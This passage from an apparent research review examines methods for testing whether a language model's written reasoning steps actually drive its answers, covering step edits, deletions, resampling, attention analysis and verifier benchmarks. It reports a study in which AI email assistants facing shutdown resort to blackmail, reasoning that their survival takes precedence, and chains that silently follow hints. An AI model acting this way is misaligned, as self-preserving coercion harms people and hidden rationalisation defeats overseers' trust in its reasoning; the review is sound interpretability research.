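The model may originally have read the written 13 and added it to the legs. In the edited run, it may then have noticed that 14 conflicts with the 169 just before it and taken the square root again to get 13. The answer would survive even though the original run depended on the written step. The model could also recalculate 13 from the lengths in the question. Making it continue in the same reply does not prevent either recalculation, because the question and the earlier steps are still in its input. Jia and Mu attribute the 94.5% bypass rate on GSM8K to arithmetic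 shortcuts, but their test can't show whether the model took such a shortcut in the original run or only after the edit made the written value unreliable.

A model that corrects an altered step, for example by writing "Wait, the square root of 169 is 13", has changed its later steps in response, so the altered step is load-bearing even though the final answer is the same. A test that compares only final answers misses this influence. Comparing continuations can catch it, but requires distinguishing correcting a step from bypassing it, and the judge's instructions greatly affected that distinction.

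A tester can rule out some of these ways of recovering the original answer by making the edits consistent. If the altered chain reads "5² + 12² = 196, and the square root of 196 is 14", it no longer contains the correct value, 169. If the answer then changes to 31, the earlier recovery relied on the 169, but if it stays at 30, the model got the 13 from the question or already held it internally. Jia and Mu changed only one step at a time and call consistent edits to several steps the natural next experiment. Other researchers resample the step, letting the model write its own alternative. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) compares a text edit with an internal patch on the same questions.

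A changed answer doesn't prove that the model needed the original step, either. If the model answers 31, it used the written 14, but it might still have computed 13 internally. This is most likely with edits such as "the answer is clearly (B)", which act as hints in the middle of the chain. Jia and Mu also raise the practical question of whether a wrong step from a tool, a retrieved document or another AI agent will carry through to the answer. Error propagation is more direct evidence on that question.

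*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, calls a reasoning chain "weak evidence about the underlying computation" if editing it rarely changes the answer.

### Removing, isolating and shuffling sentences

Some tests need only an API, the interface through which programs send text to a model and receive its replies. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 16 models this way for one or two dollars per model per task. They split each response into n sentences and sent 2n + 3 new requests: n that each left out one sentence, n that each kept only one sentence, and three with the sentences shuffled.

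*Necessity* is the fraction of sentences whose removal changes the answer, and *sufficiency* is the fraction that bring the answer back on their own. Their score combines the two:

> score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

If a chain has six sentences, two of which are necessary and one sufficient, it scores 0.33 × 0.83 = 0.28.

The results appear to differ widely between models. On judging whether film reviews are positive, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 0.1% and a sufficiency of 98.2%, while its older o4-mini had a necessity of 88.3% and a sufficiency of 1.6%. Shuffling the steps changed 91% of o4-mini's answers on this task and 0.1% of GPT-5.4's. Kimi-K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, solved 96% of school maths problems with a reasoning chain and 2% without one, but removing a single sentence changed its answer about 1% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call GPT-5.4's reasoning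 decorative, o4-mini's genuine and Kimi's a scaffold, meaning that its structure helps but its content does not. They attribute the genuine cases to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

The method can't support such firm labels. Every request still contains the question. The sufficiency prompt tells the model to rely only on the given sentence but also includes the whole review, which GPT-5.4 can surely judge without that sentence. For Kimi, deleting one sentence leaves the others, one of which may state the answer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) screens for steps that yield the answer on their own, because they distort measures of sufficiency.

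The o4-mini figures look like a measurement error. With two possible answers, random guessing would recover the original about half the time, so 1.6% would mean the model almost always picked the opposite answer. More likely, the script failed to parse many of the model's replies. An unparsed reply would count as a changed answer, which raises necessity, and as a failure to recover the original, which lowers sufficiency. Basu and Chakraborty had already found a similar fault on a news-sorting task, where correcting the parsing script cut Claude Opus's necessity from 73% to 3.5%. Two DeepSeek-R1 models also scored above 90% for necessity on maths, but there is no chance rate on that task to check for a similar fault.

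They also argue that redundancy cannot explain the low scores, but their argument reverses an inequality. They reason that if k separate routes each lead to the answer, necessity can be at most 1/k, so GPT-5.4's 0.1% implies at least 1,000 routes, which they consider absurd. But if necessity is at most 1/k, then k is at most 1/necessity, so a necessity of 0.1% allows *up to* 1,000 routes and is compatible with two. For example, a chain of reasoning about a triangle might include both "The hypotenuse is 13 cm" and "This is a 5-12-13 triangle". Deleting either sentence leaves the other to supply the 13, so neither is necessary, although the model may use both.

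One of their experiments fits this explanation. They invented reviews with a single clear cue and others with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. When the cues conflicted, necessity rose from 3% to 35% for Claude Opus and from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2. When the evidence conflicts, the remaining sentences are less able to replace the one removed.

Their proof that the score measures causal effects assumes that the model treats a shortened chain as genuine. This assumption may be safer for deletions than for insertions, since *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) found that models could rarely locate a deleted step but often spotted an irrelevant inserted one.

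"Necessity" and "sufficiency" can refer to parts of the input rather than to written steps. *Testing Explainability of Chain of Thought for Large Language Models* (2026) removes the source paragraphs that the chain cites, or keeps only those. The cited paragraphs were neither sufficient nor necessary for the models' answers, but this test does not show whether any sentence in the chain affected those answers.

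### Edits that imply a particular answer

Editing a step can change the answer to one that the edit doesn't imply. In an example from Lanham and colleagues, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. Counting changed answers can't distinguish a case like this from confusion. To tell them apart, the tester has to know which answer the edit implies.

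*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks where a fixed rule determines the answer from the written steps. In one, the model marks a chemistry answer against a list of true-or-false criteria, each worth a set number of points, and then gives the total. Switching the mark on one criterion therefore implies exactly one new total. The other tasks are checking claims through yes-or-no questions, checking statements against tables, and predicting the output of a short program after writing down its variables line by line.

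One study tested 12 open-weight models and measured how often a model's answer matched its own written steps, and how often it matched both before and after the steps were edited. On three of the four tasks, the rate of matching both times was about 18 to 23 percentage points lower on average than the rate of matching the original steps. The models therefore often gave answers consistent with their original steps but did not follow the edited ones.

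Agreement between the answer and the written steps fell most where a strong model could do without the steps. On the programming task, Qwen3-235B's answer agreed with its own written trace 74% of the time, but with an edited trace only 17% of the time. For the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, agreement was 26% in both cases. The program was still in the prompt, so the larger model could work out the output from it and disregard the trace. In the marking task, where the total has to come from the criteria, agreement for the strongest models fell by only about 6 to 13 points. These results match the earlier findings on size and difficulty, using tasks where the tester knows which answer the steps imply.

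Disregarding a false trace may also be right. The standard prompt did not mention that anyone might have altered the steps, and a model asked for a program's output has good reason to trust the program over the steps. Somov and colleagues also told the models to put the edited steps first. For Qwen3-8B, the strongest wording of this instruction raised the share of answers that matched the steps both before and after the edit from 52% to 63% on marking, but lowered it from 31% to 21% on checking claims. Training the model to prefer answers that follow the edit raised the share on marking further, to 73%, but made no real difference on claims.

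Having the model pass its steps to an external tool that applied the rule nearly eliminated the drop. Somov and colleagues infer that much of the apparent unfaithfulness came from difficulty in applying the rule, which may be true of adding up points. But the tool also changes the task, because the model only has to copy the edited steps into a request, and the answer then follows automatically. The result is therefore more useful for building systems that must obey corrections than as evidence that the model's own answer depended on the steps. Also relevant to such systems is that, without the tool, models generally followed an edit that introduced an error more readily than one that fixed a mistake.

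### Editing the reasoning of closed models

Somov and colleagues say that most closed models do not allow the control over the input and the reasoning required for such edits. Like Jia and Mu, they used open-weight models.

Basu and Chakraborty get around this by pasting the remaining sentences into a new prompt, which any API accepts. The model then reads them as quoted material in someone else's message instead of continuing its own unfinished reasoning. A reasoning model may also work through the problem privately before it replies. OpenAI does not show users o4-mini's raw reasoning, so Basu and Chakraborty removed sentences from its visible response, not from its hidden reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the model may simply have solved the question again in that hidden reasoning.

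## How much does each step matter when the model rewrites it itself?

A model that has just written "5² + 12² = 169" will almost never write "so the hypotenuse is 14 cm" next. If a tester inserts that sentence into the chain, both its oddness and the changed number may affect the model's answer. Resampling avoids this by having the model write the replacement. The tester cuts the chain just before a step and has the model continue from there to a new answer many times. Researchers call each continuation a rollout. Because the software picks tokens at random, the rollouts differ, and some begin with a step that means something else. The tester then compares the answers that follow the original step with those that follow the alternatives.

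In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call a replacement "on-policy" if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and "off-policy" otherwise. They compared the two in a scenario where an AI email assistant learns that a manager is having an affair and is about to shut it down. The models they tested often resort to blackmail. Inserting a sentence of doubt or ethical concern into the reasoning chain barely changed how often they did so when the sentence was handwritten or copied from another chain. Similar sentences that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

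However, handwritten edits sometimes have more effect than resampled ones. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of handwritten sentences and 11.4% of resampled ones had no visible effect on the surrounding text. On maths problems, the figures were 9.2% for handwritten sentences and 32.3% for resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. The earlier results from handwritten edits to maths chains therefore can't be dismissed just because the edits were off-policy.

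### Forced answers and fresh continuations

*Thought Anchors*, by Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), is the fullest study of resampling. They tested R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open-weight reasoning model from DeepSeek, on ten problems from the MATH collection that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one chain that reached the right answer and one that did not. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. GPT-4o labelled each sentence by function, such as planning, recalling a fact, calculating, or expressing doubt and backtracking. They then scored the sentences in two ways.

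*Forced-answer importance* extends Lanham and colleagues' truncation test, which cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer. The tester collects 100 answers at each cut and scores a sentence by how much the answers differ between the cut just before it and the cut just after it.

*Counterfactual importance* lets the model finish its reasoning. One set of 100 rollouts keeps the sentence Sᵢ and continues from there. The other set starts just before it, so each rollout opens with a new sentence Tᵢ. The score is

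> importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

where A is the final answer when the model keeps Sᵢ, A′ is the final answer when it writes Tᵢ instead, and ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

> D_KL(p′ ‖ p) = Σ p′(a) · ln( p′(a) / p(a) ), summed over all answers a

Suppose that 90% of the rollouts that keep a step end in 30 and 10% end in 32, while 60% of the rollouts with a different step end in 30 and 40% end in 32. The score is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. It would be zero if the step made no difference to the answers.

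The condition Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ is a semantic filter. Without it, many replacements would be rewordings such as "The hypotenuse measures 13 cm", which don't test whether the 13 matters. To apply the filter, the tester uses a small language model to turn both sentences into vectors, then computes their cosine similarity. Bogdan and colleagues kept only rollouts whose first sentence scored below 0.8, the median in their data.

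| | Forced-answer importance | Counterfactual importance |
|---|---|---|
| After the cut, the model | Answers at once | Writes new reasoning, then answers |
| Highest-scoring common sentences | Calculations | Planning, and doubt or backtracking |
| Tends to miss | Steps that take effect through later reasoning | Steps that the model would write anyway |

The same ranking appeared in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

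### Why calculations rank high on one measure and low on the other

In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first arrives at 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 0110 in binary and the initial zero does not count. The share of rollouts that reach 19 falls from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumps at sentence 13, where the model proposes converting the number to decimal first. Forcing the model to answer at that point does not reveal the jump, because it has not yet done the conversion.

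The plan largely determines the calculations that follow. If a tester cuts the chain before "6 × 65,536 = 393,216", the model will probably write the same product and reach the same answer, so the sentence gets a low counterfactual score. If the tester instead forces an answer, the same sentence can score highly because it gives the model a number it can use immediately.

A low counterfactual score therefore doesn't show that a step went unused. In the triangle problem, the model may write 13 in nearly every rollout and then add it to the legs every time. The answer depends on that step, since changing the 13 to 14 would change the sum, but resampling would show almost no effect. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* gives a similar example, in which a strong model evaluates a logical expression and gets it right from any point in the chain. Working out one part of the expression is logically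 necessary, but writing it down does not raise the model's chance of success, which was already close to 100%.

The filter also works poorly for predictable steps. When the model rewrites a calculation, the new version seldom has a different meaning, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimate becomes unreliable when only a few replacements remain, say fewer than ten. This noise probably doesn't explain why calculations rank low, because KL divergence can't fall below zero, so noise tends to push it up.

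*Legibility is Not Interpretability* uses neither the filter nor KL divergence. It scores a step by its *advantage*, which is the chance of reaching the chain's original answer with the step included, minus the chance just before it. Unlike KL divergence, the advantage shows whether a step raised or lowered that chance, and it ignores shifts among other answers. In one geometry chain, a sentence about a possible error in the problem setup had no effect, while a similar one about a possible error in a point's coordinates raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. Large effects like this are rare. In Qwen3-1.7B, run without its long reasoning mode, only 1.8% of steps changed the chance by clearly more than 10 percentage points.

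With the long reasoning mode on, calculations were among the steps that most often had such an effect in correct chains, along with expressions of doubt. This conflicts with the ranking in *Thought Anchors*, and the conflict is hard to resolve because the two studies differ in their models, problems, measures and how they divide a chain into steps. One possible explanation is that a model with 1.7 billion parameters makes more arithmetic slips than one with 14 billion, so getting a calculation right matters more.

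### Ideas that come back

A model may also write a different sentence at the cut and return to the original idea a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore search each new continuation for the closest match to the removed sentence, resample from that point, and repeat until the idea no longer reappears. The number of rounds this takes is the sentence's *resilience*. They then recalculate the KL score using only rollouts in which nothing similar to the removed sentence appears later.

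In the blackmail scenario, sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their KL score was only 0.001 to 0.003, which suggests that they did little to bring about the blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail scored higher, but this is weaker evidence because the filter selects rollouts by what happens after the cut. The model is naturally less likely to blackmail anyone in a rollout where no blackmail plan ever appears.

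Resampling can also detect influence that is spread across many steps. Macar and colleagues used 40 multiple-choice questions on which a professor's hint made the wrong answer more likely. For each question, they took a chain that followed the hint without mentioning it, put its first sentence into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 rollouts. They then repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The share of rollouts giving the hinted answer usually rose gradually along the chain. Hinted chains contained "Wait" 30% less often than unhinted ones, so the model seems to have reconsidered less. A test that scores one sentence at a time could find every sentence in such a chain unimportant, even though together they change the answer.

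### Does attention pick out the same sentences?

Bogdan and colleagues also examined the model's attention heads. Each layer has several, which attend to earlier positions in different patterns. In some heads, almost all later sentences attend to the same few earlier sentences. They call these *receiver heads* and identify them by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a distribution has a few extreme values. Heads that showed this pattern on half of the problems tended to show it on the other half (r = 0.67). Receiver heads mostly attended to planning, doubt and checking, and very little to calculations.

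To test whether these heads matter, the researchers disabled 512 of the model's 1,920 heads. Accuracy fell from 64% to 28% when they disabled receiver heads, and to 37% when they disabled other heads, matched by layer as far as possible. With 256 heads disabled, accuracy was 49% for receiver heads and 53% for the others, too close to tell apart. This is some evidence that receiver heads help with reasoning, but it doesn't show that any particular sentence helps.

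*Attention suppression* tests a sentence's influence more directly. It leaves the chain as written but blocks all attention to the sentence, in every layer and head, and measures how the model's predictions for the tokens of each later sentence change. For comparison, Bogdan and colleagues used resampling to estimate how much each sentence raises the chance that a later one appears. In a problem about page numbers, the line "So, the difference is 187 − 98 = 89" raised the chance of "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" by 24 percentage points, and that remark raised the chance of the model going through each step again by 32 points.

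They compared the methods using Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Comparison with resampling | Mean correlation | Chains with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention | 0.22 | 18 of 20 |
| Attention suppression, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 19 of 20 |
| Attention suppression, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | Not given |

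Such consistent signs are unlikely to be chance, so the methods do measure something in common. But a correlation of 0.2 means one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other. Bogdan and colleagues consider the agreement substantial, since resampling is noisy and includes effects that pass through intermediate sentences, whereas suppression isolates direct effects. They may well be right, and the higher figure for nearby sentences fits their explanation. Still, nobody could use these attention scores to predict which particular sentence would matter most under resampling. A sentence's position also affects its receiver-head score, and suppression puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

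### Thirty million tokens for one chain

Cutting the chain at a typical point leaves about half of the 4,208 tokens to regenerate. With 144 sentences and 100 rollouts from each, one chain takes roughly 144 × 100 × 2,100 ≈ 30 million tokens, and 20 chains take about 600 million. The same rollouts can be used both as continuations that keep one sentence and as continuations that replace the next. Without this reuse, the token count would double.

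Using fewer rollouts makes the results noisier. If the true chance of an answer is 50%, an estimate from 100 rollouts has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and one from 25 rollouts has 10. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) used 1.77 billion tokens to resample two small models on 100 questions, and found that most of the variation from one step to the next was sampling noise. With hundreds of rollouts per position, the estimates changed smoothly, apart from sharp changes at a few "forking points".

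Their remedy is to detect the forking points statistically and pool rollouts from neighbouring positions between those points. For a reasoning model resampled at each sentence, pooling made 30 rollouts about as accurate as 93 without it, but added almost nothing at 100 rollouts. Pooling also lost its advantage at the largest forks, which testers usually most want to measure.

Capping the length of each rollout to save money causes another problem. A later cut leaves less work to do, so the success rate may jump simply because the rest of the solution now fits under the cap. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) checked for this by giving the model a fresh start with the same total number of tokens. Of the 178 pairs of model and problem, 84 showed no apparent breakthrough, and among the rest only one breakthrough survived the full set of checks.

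### Scoring steps without writing new text

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, ICML workshop, 2026) presents AttriCoT, a method that measures influence without generating text. It splits the question and the chain into units, such as sentences, and deletes one unit at a time. After each deletion, the model processes the remaining text once to compute the probability of each token in it. If deleting "The hypotenuse is 13 cm" makes "5 + 12 + 13 = 30" much less probable, the deleted sentence influenced the sum.

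AttriCoT fits these results to a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each unit depends on earlier ones:

> mean log-probability of unit t = γₜ + Σ βⱼₜ · Iⱼ, summed over all earlier units j

Here Iⱼ is 1 if unit j is present and 0 if it is deleted, γₜ is a constant, and βⱼₜ is the influence of unit j on unit t. If the tester deletes one unit at a time and adds no penalty for large coefficients, the equations fit exactly, and each βⱼₜ is the fall in unit t's mean log-probability when unit j is missing. A chain and question with 150 units need about 150 passes of 4,200 tokens each. That makes about 630,000 tokens to process, compared with 30 million to generate.

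AttriCoT saves computation by making strong assumptions. Its equations add up separate influences, so they can't represent redundancy, and two sentences that each supply the 13 may both get a low score. AttriCoT also leaves all later sentences in place, so its score for a step's influence on the final answer misses any effect the step would have by changing them. Because it measures the probability of the original wording, a deletion can affect the score merely because the next sentence no longer follows smoothly. Wei and colleagues acknowledge the linear equations and single deletions as limitations.

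They evaluated AttriCoT with *perturbation curves*. For each unit, a method ranks the earlier units by importance. The tester deletes the top one, then the top two, and so on up to 20% of them, and plots how far the later unit's log-probability falls. A larger area under the curve means a better ranking. On school maths problems, AttriCoT beat the better of two versions of attention suppression by 3% to 19% on four models. Its lead over the rankings that language models gave when asked was much larger. In four other sets of questions, it also led on every combination of model and dataset except Qwen3-8B on logic puzzles, where attention suppression was ahead by a negligible amount.

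These curves favour AttriCoT because they score a ranking on how well it predicts almost the same quantity that AttriCoT measures to produce its ranking. The results do show that the effects of deleting single units are a good guide to the effect of deleting several together. Wei and colleagues did not include counterfactual importance in the comparison, so the results don't show whether AttriCoT agrees with resampling.

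### "True" and "decorative" thinking

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, score steps with small numerical edits and early answers. They change the numbers in a step slightly, append "The final result is", and record the probability of the answer the model gave after its full chain. They do this with the earlier steps intact, then again with the numbers in the earlier steps altered too. The *True-Thinking Score* (TTS) averages the two effects, ignoring their signs:

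> TTS = ½ × ( |effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered| )

Suppose changing 13 to 14 lowers the probability of the answer 30 from 95% to 90% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 50% to 10% when they are altered. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ × (0.05 + 0.40) = 0.225. Altering the earlier steps helps reveal the effect of a step when the intact steps would otherwise hide it.

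The researchers call steps with little effect "decorative", which in their main results means a score of 0.005 or less. On MATH problems, decorative steps made up nearly 60% of the chain for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. For a smaller DeepSeek model on harder competition problems, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Most of the low-scoring steps were calculations, but calculations are also common, and were the largest category in the *Thought Anchors* chains at 33% of sentences.

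Pruning gives some independent support to the score. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when it answered from a chain without the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but its accuracy fell quickly when high-scoring steps were deleted. Training the smaller Nemotron3-Nano-30B on pruned chains cut its reasoning on MATH problems from 732 tokens to 488, with accuracy unchanged at 88%. Many low-scoring steps therefore seem unnecessary once the rest of the chain exists.

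They may still have been needed while the model was writing the chain. TTS relies on early answers, so it can miss a step that matters only through the reasoning the model writes later. Numerical edits are also poorly suited to sentences without numbers, which include many plans. In the hexadecimal problem, the proposal to convert to decimal led the model toward the right answer, but an early answer taken straight after it would probably still be 20.

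## Can a separate verifier model tell which steps were used?

Resampling a single chain can take 30 million tokens, which makes it impractical for every answer a model gives. A verifier would process far fewer tokens, usually a few thousand, because it reads the finished chain once. Researchers would need interventions only to collect training examples for the verifier.

Barez and colleagues describe training a verifier on pairs of reasoning chains, one that the model used and one that researchers altered or invented, then testing it on prompts it has not seen. They compare this to a prover–verifier system, in which one model makes an argument and another checks it. They also warn that verifiers struggle with unfamiliar patterns of reasoning and may themselves be unfaithful.

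### What an edited chain teaches the verifier

Suppose the model's chain for the triangle problem reads "5² + 12² = 169. The hypotenuse is 13 cm. The perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm." The researchers delete the middle sentence and label the shorter chain non-causal. A classifier can get a perfect score by detecting that the 13 is used without being derived. Testing it on new prompts won't expose this shortcut if the researchers made those pairs the same way, because the new chains will have the same kind of gap.

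The recipe also labels every unedited chain as causal, whether the model used it or bypassed it. Distinguishing these two cases is the verifier's most important task, because a deployed model's chains are all unedited.

The label on the edited chain is no better supported. That chain wasn't part of the original run, so calling it non-causal doesn't describe anything the model did. The researchers could feed it back to the model and see whether the answer changes, but then the label would be based on a text edit, which has the problems of recovery and redundancy.

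### A correct step and a used step

Developers already train process reward models to score individual steps, but the training labels record whether each step is right rather than whether the model used it to reach its answer. Developers use the scores to rank solutions or to reward a model during training. The best-known set of these training labels, PRM800K, contains 800,000 human judgements on steps in solutions to maths problems. Annotators gave a step +1 if it was correct and advanced the solution, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it was wrong.

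| What the model writes and does | Verifier of correctness | Verifier of causal use |
|---|---|---|
| Writes 13 and adds it to the legs | Accepts | Accepts |
| Writes 13 but already has the answer 30 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Writes 14, adds it and answers 31 | Rejects | Accepts |
| Writes 16 but adds 13 and answers 30 | Rejects | Rejects |

If most steps in a test set are both correct and used, a verifier that only detects correctness will also seem good at detecting causal use. The test set can distinguish the two abilities only if it includes correct steps that the model didn't use or wrong steps that it relied on.

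Reward models may not check correctness closely. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, found that removing the problem statement barely changed the scores of leading reward models, while changing numbers or disrupting the order of the reasoning changed them a lot. The reward models were mostly scoring whether the text was consistent, and a chain can be consistent even if the language model wrote it to justify an answer it already had.

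### Judges that read only the text

A general-purpose language model can also act as a verifier, with a prompt and no special training. In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested three such judges, all now superseded. They started from 450 PRM800K solutions in which annotators had marked every step +1. A language model rewrote one step in each solution so that it no longer followed from the earlier steps, for instance by reversing an inequality. In one task, the judges were given the chain up to the rewritten step and had to classify whether that step followed. In a harder task, they were given the whole chain and had to find the bad step.

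| Judge | Flagged a rewritten step | Flagged a sound step | Found a fault in a sound chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most rewritten steps, but it also rejected almost 30% of the sound ones. In the whole-chain task, o4-mini picked out the exact step 68.0% of the time, compared with 55.8% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The judges also scored incomplete chains too highly. After Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps from the middle of each chain, the average completeness score was still about 3 out of 4.

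Mittal and Arike tested whether each step follows logically from earlier ones, a property they call "causality". No model had to continue from the rewritten steps, so the labels don't record whether a model used them. A judge that scored perfectly on this test would still accept a correct 13 that had no effect on the answer.

*FaithCoT-Bench* addresses the question more directly. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark from over 1,000 chains generated by Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions cover logic (LogiQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), algebra (AQuA) and biology (HLE-Bio). Two experts in language-model reasoning labelled each chain faithful or unfaithful and marked the steps responsible.

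Shen and colleagues accept that nobody can observe the model's real reasoning, so the experts looked for visible signs that a chain was unfaithful. The benchmark sorts these signs into eight types. The most common were skipping a necessary step and explaining only the chosen option in detail. Other signs included reversing an earlier conclusion without a reason and expressing confidence without support.

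They then compared the experts' labels with those of eleven detectors, including random guessing. Some detectors applied the text edits that Lanham and colleagues introduced. Others tracked the model's confidence in its answer along the chain. Two were language-model judges. Step-Judge checks single steps for errors, while Faithful-Judge assesses the chain as a whole. The table gives some of the F1 scores for Llama's chains. F1 combines the share of flagged chains that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful chains that the detector flags, and a perfect score is 100.

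| Detector | LogiQA | TruthfulQA | AQuA | HLE-Bio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.4 | 42.7 | 37.4 | 43.8 |
| Removing steps | 27.6 | 50.4 | 46.2 | 37.0 |
| Adding mistakes | 47.9 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 51.6 |
| Tracing confidence in the answer | 45.9 | 50.5 | 30.8 | 76.2 |
| Step-Judge | 59.4 | 67.3 | 70.3 | 69.2 |
| Faithful-Judge | 77.7 | 69.7 | 67.8 | 79.2 |

Judges did not consistently beat the alternatives on chains from Gemini, contrary to Shen and colleagues' conclusion. Faithful-Judge scored between 41.6 and 54.7 on these chains. On the biology chains it scored 42.5, against 66.7 for removing steps.

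Judges can also be expected to do well here whether or not they can detect causal use, because the experts labelled the chains by reading the same text that a judge reads. The evaluation prompt published with the benchmark describes the same two kinds of unfaithfulness that the experts looked for, namely justifying an answer after the fact and breaks in the reasoning. A text edit measures something the experts could not see, so when its result disagrees with their labels, either may be wrong.

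### Right answers and wrong answers

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, reanalysed the benchmark's public release and first had to correct its documentation. The release used number codes for the four combinations of right or wrong answer and faithful or unfaithful chain. The documentation swapped the codes for right and wrong answers, so anyone who followed it would have confused the two groups. The maintainers corrected the documentation in July 2026. The error did not affect the faithfulness labels.

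| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 682 | 107 |
| Wrong answer | 281 | 233 |

About 69% of the unfaithful chains in this release ended in a wrong answer. Labeling every chain with a wrong answer as unfaithful gave an AUROC of 0.70, as good as or better than any of the automatic measures that Angdembay and colleagues tried. A prompted judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 0.78. However, the share of unfaithful chains with wrong answers is only 52% in the benchmark's paper, which lists 185 unfaithful chains with right answers, compared with 107 in the later release.

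Scoring the detectors separately on right and wrong answers removes the effect of correctness. On right answers, the judge reached 0.83, and several measures based on step removal or logical support reached 0.63 to 0.67. On wrong answers, the judge fell to 0.68, and none of the automatic measures was detectably better than guessing. A detector's overall score can therefore hide how poorly it distinguishes an honest mistake from a made-up justification.

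The step-removal measure also tended to rank chains in the wrong order. It averages how much the probability of the answer changes when a tester removes each step, so a high score should indicate a faithful chain. Its AUROC was 0.35, which means that chains labelled unfaithful usually scored higher than those labelled faithful. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve the problem works out the answer again when a step is missing, whereas a model justifying an answer it could not have reached needs every step.

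That explanation fits what text edits have shown about recovery. It also means that the labels and the measure assess different things. If removing a step changes the answer, the answer depended on that step in that test, even if experts judge the chain to be a rationalisation. The measure's poor agreement with the experts therefore doesn't by itself show that it is poor at detecting causal use.

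Angdembay and colleagues concede that the experts probably knew which answers were right when they judged the chains, so some of the link between wrong answers and unfaithfulness may come from the labelling.

### Can people see which steps a model used?

The two experts agreed closely. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.81 to 0.97 out of 1, depending on the questions. But this was after they had discussed their disagreements and discarded the chains they couldn't settle. Their agreement also doesn't show that they were right about the model.

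One of the benchmark's examples has a doubtful label. The question is what "coma" originally stood for. The chain gives the word's origin, the Greek for "deep sleep", then the conclusion that it did not stand for any phrase, and then the correct option. The experts marked the chain unfaithful for overturning its earlier reasoning without explanation. But the conclusion follows from the Greek origin, and the text doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

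Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, 2025) compared people's judgements of which reasoning steps influenced later ones with the results of an intervention. They took reasoning chains that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 easy maths problems, removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. They counted the removed sentence as an influence if the later sentence's meaning changed. They then showed 80 people a later sentence and four earlier ones, exactly one of which had influenced it.

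The participants, all graduates, chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where many agreed, the most popular choice was right only about 40% of the time. In one reasoning chain, the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" and not on the sentence that had introduced the 60 metres.

This example also shows the limits of the test. The model could still get the figure of 60 metres from the question, and removing "let me break this down" changed what it wrote next but not necessarily its final answer. The study therefore does not establish that people are generally bad at recognising which steps affect the answer. However, it shows that a sentence that looks like the logical source of another may not be what prompted the model to write it, and the expert labels in *FaithCoT-Bench* depend on that kind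 of judgement.

### Probes on the model's internal states

A verifier can read more than text. The simplest verifier of internal states is a linear probe, which takes the residual stream vector h at one token position and multiplies each of its numbers by a learned weight. It adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

> P(unfaithful) = σ(b + w · h)

Here w holds the weights, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

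Angdembay and colleagues trained such probes on the final position of each *FaithCoT-Bench* chain. On chains with wrong answers, where the automatic measures had failed, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.67, but one on Qwen2.5-7B did not clearly beat guessing. On chains with right answers, the Qwen probe clearly beat guessing (0.70), while the Llama probe did not pass their significance test, although Llama had only 26 unfaithful chains with right answers. Probes trained on right answers did not work on wrong ones, or vice versa.

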